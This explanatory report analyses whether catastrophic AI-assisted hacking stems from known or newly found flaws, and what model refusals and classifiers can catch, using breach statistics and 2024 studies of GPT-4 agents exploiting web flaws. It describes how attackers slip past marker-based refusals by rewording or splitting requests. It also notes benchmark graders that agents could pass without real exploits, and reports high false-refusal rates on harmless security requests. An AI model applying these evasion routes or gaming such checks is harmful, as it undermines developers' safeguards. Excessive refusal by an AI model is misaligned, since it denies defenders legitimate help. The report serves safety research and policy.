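# Known exploits or newly found flaws: where the catastrophic risk of AI-assisted hacking lies, and what refusals can catch

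## Known flaws, unknown flaws and what a request reveals

Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider make the program do what its owner did not permit. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, or flaw. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to gain access or cause damage. Finding flaws and writing exploits used to take years of training. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a good part of both jobs. They can also explain, adapt and repair old attack tools that other people wrote.

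The companies that build these models therefore train them to refuse some requests. Safeguard designers disagree about which requests matter most. Some worry about the reuse of published flaws and known malware (software written to do harm), and others about undiscovered flaws that a model might find and combine into an attack. A request about well-known malware usually includes its name, but a request to look for mistakes in code reads the same whether the sender wants to repair the code or attack it.

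### The life of a flaw

A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker finds before the software's maintainers do, so no patch (a corrective update) exists. For example, a company's program for booking clinic appointments might include a free component that reads image files and is maintained by a few volunteers. If one of them forgot three years ago to check the size of incoming files, and an attacker is the first to notice, every clinic that runs the program is vulnerable.

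Suppose instead that a researcher notices the flaw first. She builds a file that crashes the program every time. This proof of concept shows that the flaw is real, but a working exploit would have to control the program, which is harder than crashing it. She sends the file to the maintainers with a deadline. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives maintainers 90 days. If they fix the flaw in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix; otherwise it publishes them at the deadline. Once her message arrives, the maintainers know about the flaw, so on a strict definition it is no longer a zero-day. The clinics are as exposed as before, because they still have no fix to install.

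The volunteers release a fix on day 60. The flaw receives a number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, and is now an N-day (or "one-day" in some papers), a flaw that is public or patched but still open on every machine that nobody has updated. The booking company needs until day 80 to build the repaired component into its own product, a delay that Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the "upstream patch gap". Each clinic then has to install the new version. One does so on day 82 and another on day 200, so their patch gaps, the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given machine, are 22 and 140 days.

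Publication helps attackers too, because anyone can compare the old version of the software with the new one and work out what the flaw was. Exploitation can follow within days. An AI agent from the firm Hacktron AI found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which makes remote-access tools. Google's threat analysts saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure in early 2026, and five more groups within seven days, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*.

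Owners of machines move more slowly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are catalogued flaws with evidence of use in real attacks. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEVs in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had about 50% more KEVs to deal with. The study covers incidents only up to October 2025, before AI-assisted discovery took off.

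One flaw is often not enough for an attacker. Controlling the booking program may not give access to the patient records, in which case the attacker also needs a second flaw or a stolen password. An attack chain is a series of such steps that together reach a goal none could reach alone.

### Refusal, classifier and marker

A model refuses because its developer trained it to. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, describe the usual practice. The developer writes a detailed policy, people and other models produce example requests and responses from it, and the developer trains the model on the examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training tries to make small as a sum, which in words comes to:

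L = α × (error on harmful requests, where the right response is a refusal) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests, where the right response is help)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A higher α makes the model harder to misuse but also more likely to refuse honest users.

The sum has no term for why a request is harmful. The model learns whatever features of the text go along with refusal in the examples, and some do so only by accident. Xue and colleagues took harmful training requests and removed only the harmful part, so that a question about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about opening the cabinet legally. One model refused all of these cleaned-up requests after training with no harmless examples (α = 1), and 71% of them after training at α = 0.2.

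Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, attribute part of the problem to the stock apology that begins most training refusals. A model they trained on such refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. When they cut the apology and kept only the explanation of the danger, the model answered 71% of the harmless but alarming-looking questions on one test set, up from 39%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The models were small and trained on a few hundred safety examples, so the figures are weak evidence about commercial systems, but the mechanism is probably general.

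A marker is a word, name or pattern in a request that signals danger by itself, such as the name of a malware family or the word "ransomware". It can strongly influence a model even when it is irrelevant to the request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added a single unrelated danger word to prompts that eight models had answered, and refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. A model that relies on markers may refuse to help an administrator who asks whether her server is safe from a named virus, and may help an attacker who leaves the name out.

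A classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests, answers or both, and blocks some of them. The developer can retrain it or change its cut-off without touching the main model, and can apply a looser setting to some customers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses classifiers in this way. Automatic safeguards on its most capable models block prohibited work, such as ransomware development, request by request, while security professionals can apply to a verification programme for riskier work that has honest uses. A classifier also learns from examples, so it can still rely on markers, but it has the advantage that the developer can give it more information to examine.

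### What counts as catastrophic

Without a figure, "catastrophic" could describe anything from a disruption at one company to a national emergency. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for releasing dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is a usable threshold for catastrophe. OpenAI also asks whether the harm is new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. A model's uplift is what it adds to an attacker's existing means, so a model that only repeats what a web search would find provides little uplift.

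Ordinary cybercrime falls far below the threshold. IBM puts the average cost of a data breach at $6 million (cited in Security Management, *Threat Actors Embrace AI*, 2026). According to Verizon's review of the year, the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted production for five weeks and did £1.9 billion of damage (summarised in Munera, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Victims reported a total of $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 85% of it from fraud (Help Net Security, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, 2026). IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, attributes $8.6 billion to investment scams and only $435 million to data breaches.

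If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, one catastrophe would cost as much as nearly ten such years of losses reported to the FBI, about eighty attacks the size of the one on Jaguar Land Rover, or about 33,000 average breaches. The FBI counts only the losses victims report, so the real gap is smaller by an unknown amount.

An attack could become catastrophic by hitting a great many machines at once, or by hitting a few on which lives depend. Linder and colleagues rate requests by the harm that could follow, and one of their gravest examples is a request to change when a hospital's backup generators take over. Making that change requires access to the hospital's systems but no unknown flaw, and most of the request is worded like routine maintenance.

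### Three positions on where the danger lies

What might be called the reuse view holds that most attackers rely on known techniques and that safeguards should target those. Verizon and Anthropic examined accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. For the median technique these users sought help with, 55 known pieces of malware already did the same job, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. Guru and colleagues' longer analysis covers 832 accounts and overlaps heavily with Verizon's. It found that 560 users were developing malware and about 65% wanted to disguise files or code. Such work falls into named categories that a model can learn to recognise. Refusal would then deny help to the largest group of attackers, many of whom lack the skill to do without it.

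The evidence is good on techniques and weaker on what refusals can catch. Neither analysis records how users worded their requests, and both cover only people whom Anthropic caught, a group that probably over-represents conspicuous users. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk users often look ordinary. Verizon's analysts, quoted in TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, added that their assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published". A refusal may also prevent little uplift. If 55 programs already do a job, refusing to write another may delay a competent criminal by only an afternoon.

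The discovery view focuses on attacks that could reach the catastrophic threshold rather than on the average attack. A known flaw exposes fewer targets each day as owners update, whereas a zero-day in common software leaves every copy open at once, with no patch to install. OpenAI says that novel operations, including those that use new zero-days, "generally pose the most serious threat, as they are unpredictable and scarce". Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of attacks does a disproportionate share of the harm. Attacks on unpatched flaws are also not rare. Munera reports that, by Verizon's count, attackers used 29% of the 2025 entries on CISA's list before public disclosure.

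Requests to find flaws are hard for a model to judge because they can be dual-use, with a defender and an attacker asking for the same thing in the same words. Linder and colleagues give the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws, which may come from the code's owner or from someone who has just stolen it. An attacker can also split a plan into many small, innocent requests. Refusing all such requests would take the tool away from the people who fix software. The discovery view has not yet established that catastrophe requires an unknown flaw. A known flaw that most owners have not patched might serve an attacker almost as well, and the hospital example does not depend on either kind of flaw.

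People who hold the patching-and-access view think that both camps expect too much from refusals. A patch stops every attacker, including one who uses another company's model or no AI at all, whereas a refusal stops only the person who asked that model in those words. On the figures above, attackers needed four days to exploit the BeyondTrust flaw, and the median organisation needs 43 days to close a flaw known to be exploited, so shortening those 43 days may bring the largest gain. For requests that remain ambiguous, knowing who is asking may help more than studying the words. Linder and colleagues suggest tiered access, in which users who prove their identity and purpose get fuller help than anonymous ones. Faster patching can't help with a flaw that only the attacker knows until a defender finds it too.

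### Whether the flaw is known and whether the request shows it

Much of the argument conflates whether the flaw is known with whether the request contains a marker. The two vary independently, which gives four cases. All the examples below could come from an honest user.

| Flaw | Marker in the request? | Example | Likely result if the model refuses by markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | An administrator gives a flaw's catalogue number and asks whether attackers have an exploit for it | The model may refuse a defender |
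| Known | No | A developer pastes the old and new versions of a file and asks what the change prevents | The model answers, and the answer also describes the weakness of machines without the update |
| Unknown | Yes | A tester asks for "zero-days" in her own company's login page | The model may refuse because of the word |
| Unknown | No | A developer pastes a file and asks for a list of mistakes | The model answers, and the list may contain a flaw that nobody else knows |

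The reuse view fits the first row and the discovery view fits the last. The second row shows why refusals may not catch most attacks, even if most attacks use known flaws. Google's analysts, in Greig's account, think attackers may find AI more useful for comparing product versions and patches than for discovering zero-days. That work targets known flaws, and attackers can ask for help with it without using any alarming words. The third row shows that refusals can still be useful even if the worst attacks use unknown flaws, since a careless attacker who asks outright for a zero-day is easy to turn away.

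Whether a flaw is known depends on the date. The same request to review the image component concerns an unknown flaw in the week before the researcher finds it and a known one after day 60. A model whose training data ends earlier may have no way to tell which it is. A marker, by contrast, is part of the request's text, and the sender can often remove it by rephrasing.

A single attack can also pass through several rows. After entering through the BeyondTrust flaw, which an AI agent had only recently found, the attackers installed malware that Google's analysts could identify by name. A safeguard that missed the first step might still have caught a later one if the attackers had asked a model for help with it.

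## Up to 2023: what attackers used before AI could find flaws

The best evidence for the reuse view comes from the years before 2023, when people still had to find flaws and write exploits themselves. Most attackers used only flaws that were already public. It is harder to say whether this was also true of the few attacks that did the most damage.

### Zero-days in the antivirus records

Zero-day attacks are hard to count because nobody knows what to look for while one is under way. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for past attacks instead. They used a log in which the antivirus company Symantec recorded the programs, harmless or not, downloaded by customers who had agreed to share data. It held 32 billion reports from 11 million computers, starting in February 2008. Once a flaw became public and Symantec could recognise the malicious files that exploited it, they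 searched the log for the digital fingerprints of those files. If a file appeared there before the flaw's disclosure date, they counted a zero-day attack.

They found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, which suggests that the attackers chose their targets. Attacks on the other three reached between about 20,000 and 1.5 million.

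After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. The top of that range may overstate the change, because the count uses downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. But the number of different files exploiting the flaws also rose, by a factor of at least 183. Bilge and Dumitras think this is most likely because other malware authors adopted exploits that had already worked.

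The method also missed a lot. Symantec's analysts knew of 31 zero-days from the same four years, and the search recovered only seven of them. It could not detect attacks on websites, and it had difficulty detecting exploits hidden in documents and malware that changes its fingerprint from copy to copy. A sample of eleven million ordinary computers was also unlikely to include the target of a narrow attack, such as one on a single ministry. Zero-day attacks were therefore more common than the 18 suggest, and the durations are minimums. These gaps do not as easily explain why there were only a handful of victims before disclosure and many attackers after it.

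### When a new exploit is worth building

Attacks on the web concentrated on about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) explains this by the work involved. Writing an exploit takes a lot of skilled work at the start, but keeping it in use takes little, mostly disguising the malware again when antivirus programs learn to recognise it. An attacker who wants many machines and doesn't care whose they are therefore has good reason to keep using an old exploit until too few machines are vulnerable to it. The paper calls this kind of attacker "work-averse".

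In their model there are N machines, and the attacker's current exploits work on a share θ of them. Owners patch at a rate λ, so the number still open after time t is

N × θ × e^(−λt)

A new exploit costs C once and opens a further share Δθ that the old exploits cannot reach. If each open machine earns the attacker r per day, and the attacker discounts future income at a rate δ, adding up the income from the extra machines as patches close them gives a simple break-even rule:

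build the exploit if C < r × N × Δθ ÷ (λ + δ)

The full model also gives the wait before the next exploit. A higher C lengthens the wait, and more newly reachable machines shorten it.

Suppose an attacker has an exploit for a program on 50,000 computers and earns one cent a day from each. Owners fix the flaw on 90% of the machines within six months, though Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that this can take longer. The average machine then stays vulnerable for 79 days and earns the attacker 79 cents, ignoring discounting. A second exploit, for another flaw in the same program, would cost $30,000. It is worth nothing on the first day because the old exploit already reaches every machine. As owners fix the first flaw but not the second, the attacker could use the new exploit to regain access to their machines. It would pay for itself once owners had fixed the first flaw on about 38,000 machines,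 which takes about 16 weeks.

In the same example, an attacker who can adapt somebody else's exploit for $300 needs only 380 machines, and the new exploit pays off within a day. A spy who wants one particular computer, and values its contents at $1 million, will pay the $30,000 straight away if there is no cheaper way in.

Allodi and colleagues tested the theory on Symantec records from more than a million computers, followed for up to three years. They arranged the records into pairs of successive attacks on similar machines. A work-averse attacker should mostly exploit the same flaw again, sometimes move to a flaw in another version of the software, and almost never exploit a second flaw in the same version. The frequencies of the pairs followed this order for browser plug-ins. For server software, the last two kinds were too close in frequency to rank, and for Internet Explorer the order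 was reversed. A single pair of flaws caused the reversal. The exploit for one was essentially the other's code rearranged, with different variable names, so it took almost no work to make. This fits the theory, though an explanation found afterwards is weaker support than a successful prediction.

Attackers in these records kept using old exploits for years. In about 20% of cases where two attacks came 1,000 days apart, both used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the theory, put the time before attackers replaced an exploit at two years.

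The evidence has gaps that favour the theory. Allodi and colleagues could identify a flaw only by its number in the public catalogue, so their data could not include attacks on flaws that stayed secret. Their regression also explains little more than a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked. A shortage of people able to write exploits might produce the same pattern as a dislike of work. Allodi and colleagues think this less likely, because many competing sellers offered exploits on underground markets. Which explanation is right may not matter much for AI, since making exploits easier to write would speed up new ones in both cases.

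The model deliberately leaves out attackers who pursue particular targets. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2023) covers them, using public reports on 350 campaigns by 86 advanced persistent threat groups, many of them working for states. According to the summary of *Why are you not updating?*, a 2022 SFSCON talk on the study, these groups also avoid extra work and prefer known flaws. Compared with installing updates at once, waiting a month multiplied an organisation's odds of compromise by 4.9, and waiting three months multiplied them by 9.1. This strongly supports the patching-and-access view. But an organisation that updated immediately could still be compromised by 14% to 33% of attacks, and public reports probably miss campaigns that nobody noticed.

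### How long a flaw stays secret

Attackers may have preferred known flaws because unknown ones were scarce or short-lived. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses unusual data on this question. A group of exploit developers, identified only as BUSBY, gave the research institute RAND information on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. More than half were still secret.

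Exploits and the flaws behind them survived for an average of 6.9 years after the group first found them. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Many were still secret when the study ended, so the average depends on extending a fitted curve past the data. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.4 to 8.8 years.

Once the developers had found a suitable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to build an exploit. Assuming a salary of $150,000 and about a month to find the flaw, Ablon and Bogart estimated a labour cost of roughly $30,000, the figure in the example above. Equipment and scarcity could push the price far higher. Ablon and Bogart concluded that a serious attacker could always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

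They also estimated that other people find and publish 5.7% of the stockpiled flaws in a typical year, under 1% in 90 days, and about 40% over the whole 14 years. The yearly figure looks low given the average lifetime of 6.9 years, which would mean losing about 13% a year if the risk were steady. Part of the gap is probably because the 5.7% is a median over years that differed widely and covers a larger set of exploits than the lifetime estimate.

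Other evidence points to faster rediscovery. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that 12.7% had at least two independent discoverers, rising to 21.9% for Android in 2016 and 2017. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, an exploit seller at Exodus, disputed the long lifetimes from experience and put the average nearer one year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often secret flaws became public. A government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret would rather know how often a rival finds it and also keeps it secret, but no public data can show that.

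Even a zero-day that stays unknown for only a year gives an attacker enough time to plan and carry out an attack. Well-funded attackers could get zero-days before AI, but most attacks didn't use them because something easier worked. Ablon and Bogart asked whether zero-days were "even that big of a deal", given how many people failed to patch known flaws. They made an exception for hardened targets, where an unknown flaw may be the only way in.

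### How the NSA's chief hacker described the work

In January 2016 Rob Joyce, then head of the unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that breaks into foreign networks, gave a rare public talk on how to keep such attackers out. Joyce thought people overrated zero-days. The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) quotes him as saying that for large corporate networks, "persistence and focus will get you in without a zero day". The usual ways in were malicious email attachments, infected websites, removable drives and known flaws that nobody had patched. His teams often found administrators' passwords stored in scripts. When they retested a network two years after reporting its flaws, they tried those flaws first, and many still worked.

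Stolen passwords matter especially for AI safeguards, because someone who logs in with one needs no exploit. *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2016) reports that Joyce rated stealing passwords above zero-days. Joyce also described waiting for a company to give a supplier remote access. Motherboard reports that he advised worrying about employees' home laptops, on which their children might have installed games the night before.

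Joyce had a motive to play down zero-days, because critics were faulting the NSA for keeping flaws secret instead of reporting them. He told the audience that the agency held very few. His account still agrees with the evidence on state-backed groups, but people sometimes apply it too broadly. He was speaking about big corporate networks, and breaking into a military system or an isolated industrial plant might take more than patience.

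### Seven of the worst attacks

If attackers mostly reused known exploits, they might also have done so in the most damaging attacks. The table covers seven of the best-known cases. A supply-chain attack reaches victims through a supplier they trust, for example by hiding malware in a genuine update.

| Attack | Means of entry | Time since a patch | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (discovered 2010) | Unknown flaws: four Windows zero-days | No patch existed | About 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges; no agreed sum |
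| WannaCry (May 2017) | Patched flaw in Windows | 59 days | $4 billion to $8 billion |
| NotPetya (June 2017) | Supply chain: a poisoned update to Ukrainian tax software. It then spread through the same Windows flaw and stolen passwords | 105 days for the Windows flaw | $10 billion |
| SolarWinds (2020) | Supply chain: a poisoned update to network-management software | Not applicable, as the update carried the malware | No agreed total; about $90 million in insured losses |
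| Colonial Pipeline (May 2021) | Stolen password for a remote-access account | Not applicable | $4.4 million ransom and a five-day shutdown of a major US fuel pipeline |
| Log4Shell (December 2021) | Unknown flaw in a widely used logging component, then the same flaw after the patch | First known attacks about nine days before disclosure; others long after the patch | No agreed total |
| MOVEit (May 2023) | Unknown flaw in file-transfer software | Attacks began four days before the patch | About $16 billion on a crude estimate |

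*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives the interval for WannaCry. The damage figures are rough and don't all measure the same thing. The $10 billion for NotPetya was a White House estimate. The MOVEit figure multiplies about 95 million affected people by $165, an average cost per stolen record from much smaller breaches, so it could be far too high.

Three of the seven cases began with an unknown flaw, a much larger share than the studies of ordinary attacks would suggest. The cases in the table were chosen for their fame, so this share doesn't measure how often the worst attacks begin that way. But it is enough to reject the idea that the worst attacks are just larger versions of the average one. Colonial Pipeline fits Joyce's account best. The attackers logged in with a single password, and the attack shut down a pipeline that carried almost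 half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. No safeguard against finding or exploiting flaws would have prevented that login.

Most of the costly attacks reached many victims. WannaCry and NotPetya were worms, which spread from machine to machine without anyone's help. The SolarWinds and MOVEit attackers each went through a product that thousands of organisations used. The number of victims attackers could reach through the first flaw mattered more than whether that flaw was new. This supports the reuse view, or at least weakens the assumption that a disaster needs a zero-day.

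MOVEit is a difficult case for that view because the attackers were criminals after money who hit as many organisations as they could, yet they used a zero-day. The break-even rule explains why. A file-transfer server holds the data of many customers, so it is worth far more to an extortionist than a home computer is to someone who rents out hacked machines at a cent a day. With 1,000 vulnerable servers, an attacker recovers the price of a $30,000 exploit by making an average of $30 per server. The work-averse attacker reuses old exploits because the usual victim is worth little, but the same reasoning favours a new exploit when victims are worth a lot.

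WannaCry and NotPetya also support the reuse view less than the table suggests. Both used EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA had written while Microsoft still didn't know about the Windows flaw. Microsoft released its patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. The flaw was an N-day by the time of the worms, but there would have been no leaked exploit to reuse if someone with a state's resources hadn't found the flaw first. If AI models had been able to help at the time, a request to adapt the leaked code might well have contained a marker, the name EternalBlue, but the original search for the flaw would not have needed one.

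These two attacks therefore support both sides of the argument. Safeguards against reusing known exploits might have hindered the people who did the damage, and safeguards against finding new flaws might have prevented the exploit from existing. Patching the victims' machines earlier would have stopped both worms from spreading through the flaw, although NotPetya could still have spread using stolen passwords.

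None of the seven attacks came near the threshold for catastrophe. NotPetya did $10 billion in damage, a twentieth of the $200 billion threshold, and no attack in the table killed thousands of people. The record before 2023 therefore can't show how a catastrophe would begin. It does give a reason to distrust the typical attack as a guide, because attackers' habit of reusing exploits depended on new ones being expensive. Allodi and colleagues note that when a new exploit costs nothing, their model allows for the attacker that older security theory assumed, who can use any flaw at any time. Before 2023, attackers came close to that only in special cases, such as the near-copy for Internet Explorer and the leak of EternalBlue.

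## 2023 and 2024: early models needed the flaw described to them

In 2024, researchers began testing whether a language model could break into real software on its own. They used GPT-4 and other models of its generation, so the scores are now out of date. But the tests shaped how people thought about cyber misuse, because the first one seemed to settle the argument in favour of the reuse view. In that test, GPT-4 could exploit most known flaws when given a description of them, but almost none without one.

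### Fifteen published flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 publicly known flaws, 14 from the CVE list and one from an academic paper. The flaws affected websites, Python packages and software that runs programs in isolated compartments, and eight were rated high or critical in severity. All were in open-source software because the researchers had to rebuild each vulnerable system in a closed test environment.

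GPT-4 worked as an agent. A 91-line program carried out each action the model chose, returned the result and prompted it for the next one. The agent could use a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a tool for running code. It also received the public description of the flaw, which often explains what is wrong without giving the steps of an attack. The researchers checked by hand whether each attack had worked.

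GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given five tries at each. A single try succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none, and the open-source vulnerability scanners ZAP and Metasploit found none of the flaws they could be run on. A successful exploit cost $8.80 on average in OpenAI fees, compared with an estimated $25 for half an hour of an expert's time.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%), though it identified the right flaw in five cases. The agent usually settled on one type of attack and kept trying variations of it instead of moving on to another. Fang and colleagues suspected that better planning would help.

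The 15 flaws were a small sample and not a random one. If they had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 62% to 96% with the description and from about 1% to 30% without it. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but neither percentage is a reliable estimate for flaws in general.

GPT-4 might also have remembered some of the attacks from its training data. This probably explains little, because 11 of the flaws became public after the data ended and GPT-4 exploited nine of those. A more serious problem is that the agent could search the web. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher Rohlf (2024) found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long and all linked from the official database entries. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions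 and no search tool, it failed, because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. The researchers had withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request and had not released their code, so outsiders could not check how often the agent had looked up an exploit online.

Other tests from the same month suggest that writing an exploit from scratch was still hard. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, used small, randomly generated vulnerable programs so that no model could have seen them before. Most models scored zero at exploiting the programs' database flaws, and GPT-4 scored 20%. The tests scored the models' answers without giving them agent tools, so they may understate what GPT-4 could do. In August, Meta's next round, *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), found only "incremental progress".

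### Why the result favoured the reuse view

If Rohlf was right, the agent was reusing published exploits, much as attackers had done before 2023, and so added little to what they could already do. Attackers could still use it to try known flaws cheaply on many machines during the weeks that owners take to patch. The model seemed unable to find new flaws.

The need for a description also made attacks easier to catch, because the attacker had to put it in the request, where the model could refuse it or a classifier could flag it. GPT-4's safety training prevented none of its 13 exploits, but on these figures, blocking every request that contained a description of the flaw would have prevented 12 of them.

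Such a block would have had the usual weaknesses of relying on markers, since honest administrators use the same descriptions and attackers can reword them. The experiment showed that the model needed information about the flaw, but did not test whether a safeguard could recognise that information.

### Flaws withheld from the agent

The same group soon found that the agent's design was part of the difficulty. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) divided the work among several copies of GPT-4. A planner explored the website and decided what to try, and a manager passed each job to one of six specialist agents, most of them built for one type of attack or one tool. If a specialist failed, the manager could send it back with better instructions or call another, so no single agent had to abandon its plan and start again.

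They tested the team on 14 web flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended, and told it nothing about them. Each specialist did get five or six documents about its type of attack, and a user account if the attack required one. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five tries, about twice the share that a single GPT-4 agent exploited without descriptions of the flaws. An agent with the descriptions exploited about 75%. Two open models exploited none, partly because they refused more often. One, Llama 3.1, refused 31% of the time.

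A single run succeeded 18% of the time. If every flaw had been equally hard, five runs would have exploited about 63% of them. The actual figure was 42%, so the successes were concentrated on the easier flaws. One of the flaws the team never exploited was on a page that the website didn't mention. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) add that replacing GPT-4 with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, didn't improve the results.

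The maintainers already knew about all of these flaws, although the title calls them zero-days. Each had a CVE number from between February and May 2024. The flaws were unknown only to the agent, because GPT-4's training data was older and the researchers made sure it did not look them up. The agent was in the position of an attacker in the clinic booking example who missed the announcement on day 60.

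An agent in that position has to find the mistake itself, as in a real search. But somebody had already found each of these flaws, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those they could exploit by hand, so every program the team examined contained a mistake that could be found. Someone looking for a new flaw in widely used software doesn't know whether there is one to find, and must find something that every earlier reviewer missed.

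The nearest thing to a real discovery happened by accident, when an agent attacking a program for managing websites exploited, in one run, a flaw other than the one in the CVE entry.

Later writers have not always kept the distinction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists "zero-day autonomous exploitation by agent teams" among the developments that older surveys missed, and a reader could easily take this to mean flaws that nobody knew about.

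### CVE-Bench: the same flaws with and without a description

The two experiments are hard to compare because they used different flaws. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested both conditions on one larger set of 40 critical flaws in free web applications, all published in May and June 2024. A person needed between 5 and 24 hours to rebuild and exploit each flaw. An agent succeeded if it achieved any of eight goals, such as crashing the site, reading a secret table or logging in as the administrator. In one condition the agent received the public description of the flaw, and in the other it received only the goals and the site's address. Three kinds of agent, all running GPT-4o, made five attempts in each condition.

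The published scores conflict. The results section gives a best score of 13% without the description and 25% with it, but the abstract gives 13% as the highest score overall. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on hacking agents, lists the original best scores as 10% (four flaws) without the description and 12.5% (five flaws) with it.

A description might help so little partly because an agent without one can look for the easiest way in. The agent AutoGPT did better without descriptions because it found flaws that were easier to exploit than the ones in the catalogue. For example, it got into a payroll program through the login form, although the CVE entry was about a different page. Much of another agent's success came from sqlmap, a free program that automatically finds and exploits a common type of database flaw, and which criminals could already use without AI.

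The grading also had faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which audited several benchmarks, found that CVE-Bench counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command had never run. This inflated the success rate in the audit's test by 32.5 percentage points. That is more than any score in the original CVE-Bench paper, so the figure must come from a different test run and can't be subtracted from the published scores. For another goal, an agent could pass by contacting a server directly when it was supposed to make the website do so.

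The table gives the share of flaws that each agent exploited in at least one of five tries. The single-agent figures in the second row follow from the ratios that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Flaws | With the description | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, one GPT-4 agent | 15 | 87% | 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues, one GPT-4 agent | 14 | about 75% | about 21% |
| Zhu and colleagues, team of GPT-4 agents | 14 | not tested | 42% |
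| CVE-Bench, best GPT-4o agent | 40 | 25% or 12.5% | 13% or 10% |

The description helped in every comparison, but by very different amounts. The drop from 87% to 7% was the most extreme and best-known result of the period.

### Refusal by topic

Developers meanwhile had to decide which cyber requests their models should refuse. According to Linder and colleagues, many policies banned broad topics or listed forbidden offensive techniques. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the same research, adds that some policies relied on the user's stated purpose. Training on plainly malicious requests fits this approach, because such examples are easy to write and label, but it gives a model little practice with dual-use requests.

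Meta's tests show the change in behaviour. The first CyberSecEval, in December 2023, asked models for help with ten categories of attack from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and used another model to judge the answers. Models complied with 52% of the requests on average, compared with 28% in the second round, in March and April 2024. The two rounds covered different models, but Bhatt and colleagues also saw more outright refusals in the second, which they took as a sign of specific safety training.

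Not all of these requests were plainly malicious. One published example asks for a script to scan a network for services with a serious type of flaw, which is routine work for an administrator. A model that refuses it scores well on this test and is less useful to defenders. Bhatt and colleagues recognised the problem and added a second test, made up of harmless cybersecurity requests that might look malicious to a model. It measures the

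false refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests in the test

Several models refused fewer than 15% of the harmless requests. CodeLlama-70B, a Meta coding model, refused 70%. It refused attack requests about as well as the other leading models did, so its extra false refusals brought no obvious safety benefit.

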